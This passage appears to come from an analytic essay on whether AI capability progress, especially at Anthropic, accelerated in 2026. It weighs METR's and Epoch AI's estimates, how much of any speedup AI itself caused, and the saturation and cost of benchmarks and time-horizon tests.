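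METR estimated only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it gave two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, which would make its later progress look too fast, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises nearly the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index compared with Epoch AI's.

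Catching up could also explain the gap. Suppose the industry's best models and Anthropic's own both used to gain 15 points a year, and Anthropic's were 8 points behind in October 2025. If the industry's best then gained 21 points in a year and Anthropic's gained 29, Anthropic would have caught up, and the speedups would be 1.4 and 1.9. Both would be correct, but someone forecasting when more capable AI will arrive should give more weight to the 1.4, because a company can't keep catching up once it has the best models.

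### One jump or a lasting change?

An index that had been rising 15 points a year can rise 29 in a year because the pace of progress has nearly doubled, or because one unusually good model added 14 points at once while the old pace continued. The two cases look the same after one year, but after two the total gain would be 58 points in the first case and 44 in the second.

Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new, larger tier, and suggests that progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR, which saw the compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks it was reasonable to infer a single jump from the public models, but that the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving faster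 than the old trend.

The data could also reflect both a jump and a faster trend. On dprkay's version of the graph, a jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. If the faster trend starts ten weeks after staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to give them time to learn to use it, it is 1.69 times as steep. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. That would be more worrying than a steady doubling, since it implies that the acceleration is still growing, but dprkay adds that the pattern might just be noise.

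### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It considered this very uncertain, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. The same calculation for other values gives:

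| Pace compared with before | Progress multiplier if AI caused 80% of the increase | Progress multiplier if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 |

These figures leave out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, so the true multipliers would be somewhat higher.

Benchmark scores can't show AI's share, because a model gets the same score whether people or AI had the ideas behind it. METR had to rely on interviews and internal data, the most important of which are not public. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't judge whether it is a serious alternative. Staff did not agree on AI's share, but some of their evidence does point to AI. One researcher said staff now try far more ideas, including some they would once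 have skipped because the coding alone took a day or two.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series of posts begun in 2024) questions whether coding agents caused Anthropic's speedup. The industry's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until about a year later. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nostalgebraist suggests that the second speedup may simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training reaching Anthropic late. In 2024, nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because the agents weren't good enough.

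This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It doesn't directly contradict the claim that AI had become the main cause a year later, but it removes one reason to believe it. OpenAI's pace apparently stayed high after 2024 without a continuing cause such as help from AI, so a pace that stays high for a year need not have one. The data are sparse, and a second doubling at OpenAI would be harder to explain without a continuing cause.

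A second METR report, in November, examined a possible case at OpenAI, a recent jump in how well its models predict text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that help from AI isn't needed to explain this jump either. On gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, using plenty of spare compute. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

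*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI published in November as evidence against METR's conclusion. The number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising, even though researchers' use of tokens and coding tools had risen by about 900% since July and code per contributor had grown enough to suggest, on a naive reading, an eightfold gain in productivity. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a large gain too, since its models are not far behind.

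However, a flat count of experiments is weak evidence against a speedup. OpenAI's researchers may have run out of chips for additional experiments and used AI to choose better ones, which would speed up progress without changing the count. The figures are stronger evidence against measuring research by tokens or code, since both clearly rose far more than the number of experiments.

Supporters of METR's conclusion point out that it surprised people well placed to judge. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. Cotra works out what a doubled pace implies about researchers. In her model, capability is the product of training compute and better methods. Since AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times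 as fast to double the overall pace, though she uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speedup is uncertain. If research depends equally on labour and compute for experiments, the speedup in labour is the square of the speedup in methods, or between 4 and 9. She then raises her estimate of the labour speedup to about 10 because ideas get harder to find.

Cotra finds it encouraging that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October, when they put their speedup at about 12 on average in informal emoji polls on Slack. But METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, and the figures are close only if AI caused all or nearly all of the doubling. With a progress multiplier of 1.67 instead of 2, Greenblatt's constants imply a speedup of only about 3.5. So the same finding about models is compatible with staff working 3.5 or 10 times as fast.

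### Tasks with clear answers

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Most benchmarks also use such tasks, because a computer can easily grade them. For example, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test is an unusually clean measure because nobody has to judge the quality of the result, but someone other than the model has already decided what to improve and how to measure the improvement.

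Laboratories also find it easier to train models on such tasks. Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and strengthens whatever worked, so it works best when a computer can check the answers. In April, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

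If AI gets twice as good each year at questions with clear answers but no better at choosing which questions to ask, an index that measures only the first skill will show rapid progress, even though the laboratory may still be slow to find its next big idea. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tried to measure more of what such an index misses by adding tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at such tasks than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, called the more creative tests a welcome change but said much more work was needed.

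### When the tests run out

A benchmark stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Anthropic says the same happened within fifteen months to CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research.

By February 2026, the tasks used to measure METR's time horizon were also becoming too easy, though the measure was meant to last longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it can complete half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is over 14 months of progress if time horizons double every four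 months. The test could therefore hardly distinguish the model from one released a year later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A laboratory that replaces its tests like this also has to run some older models on the new tasks. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a change in the trend comes from the models or the tests.

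Harder tasks also make testing more expensive. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, but Cotra notes that for the longest tasks these times are more often guesses than measurements. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, a model released a year after Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of at least 128 hours. To measure that, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person more than three working weeks, and enough people willing to do them.
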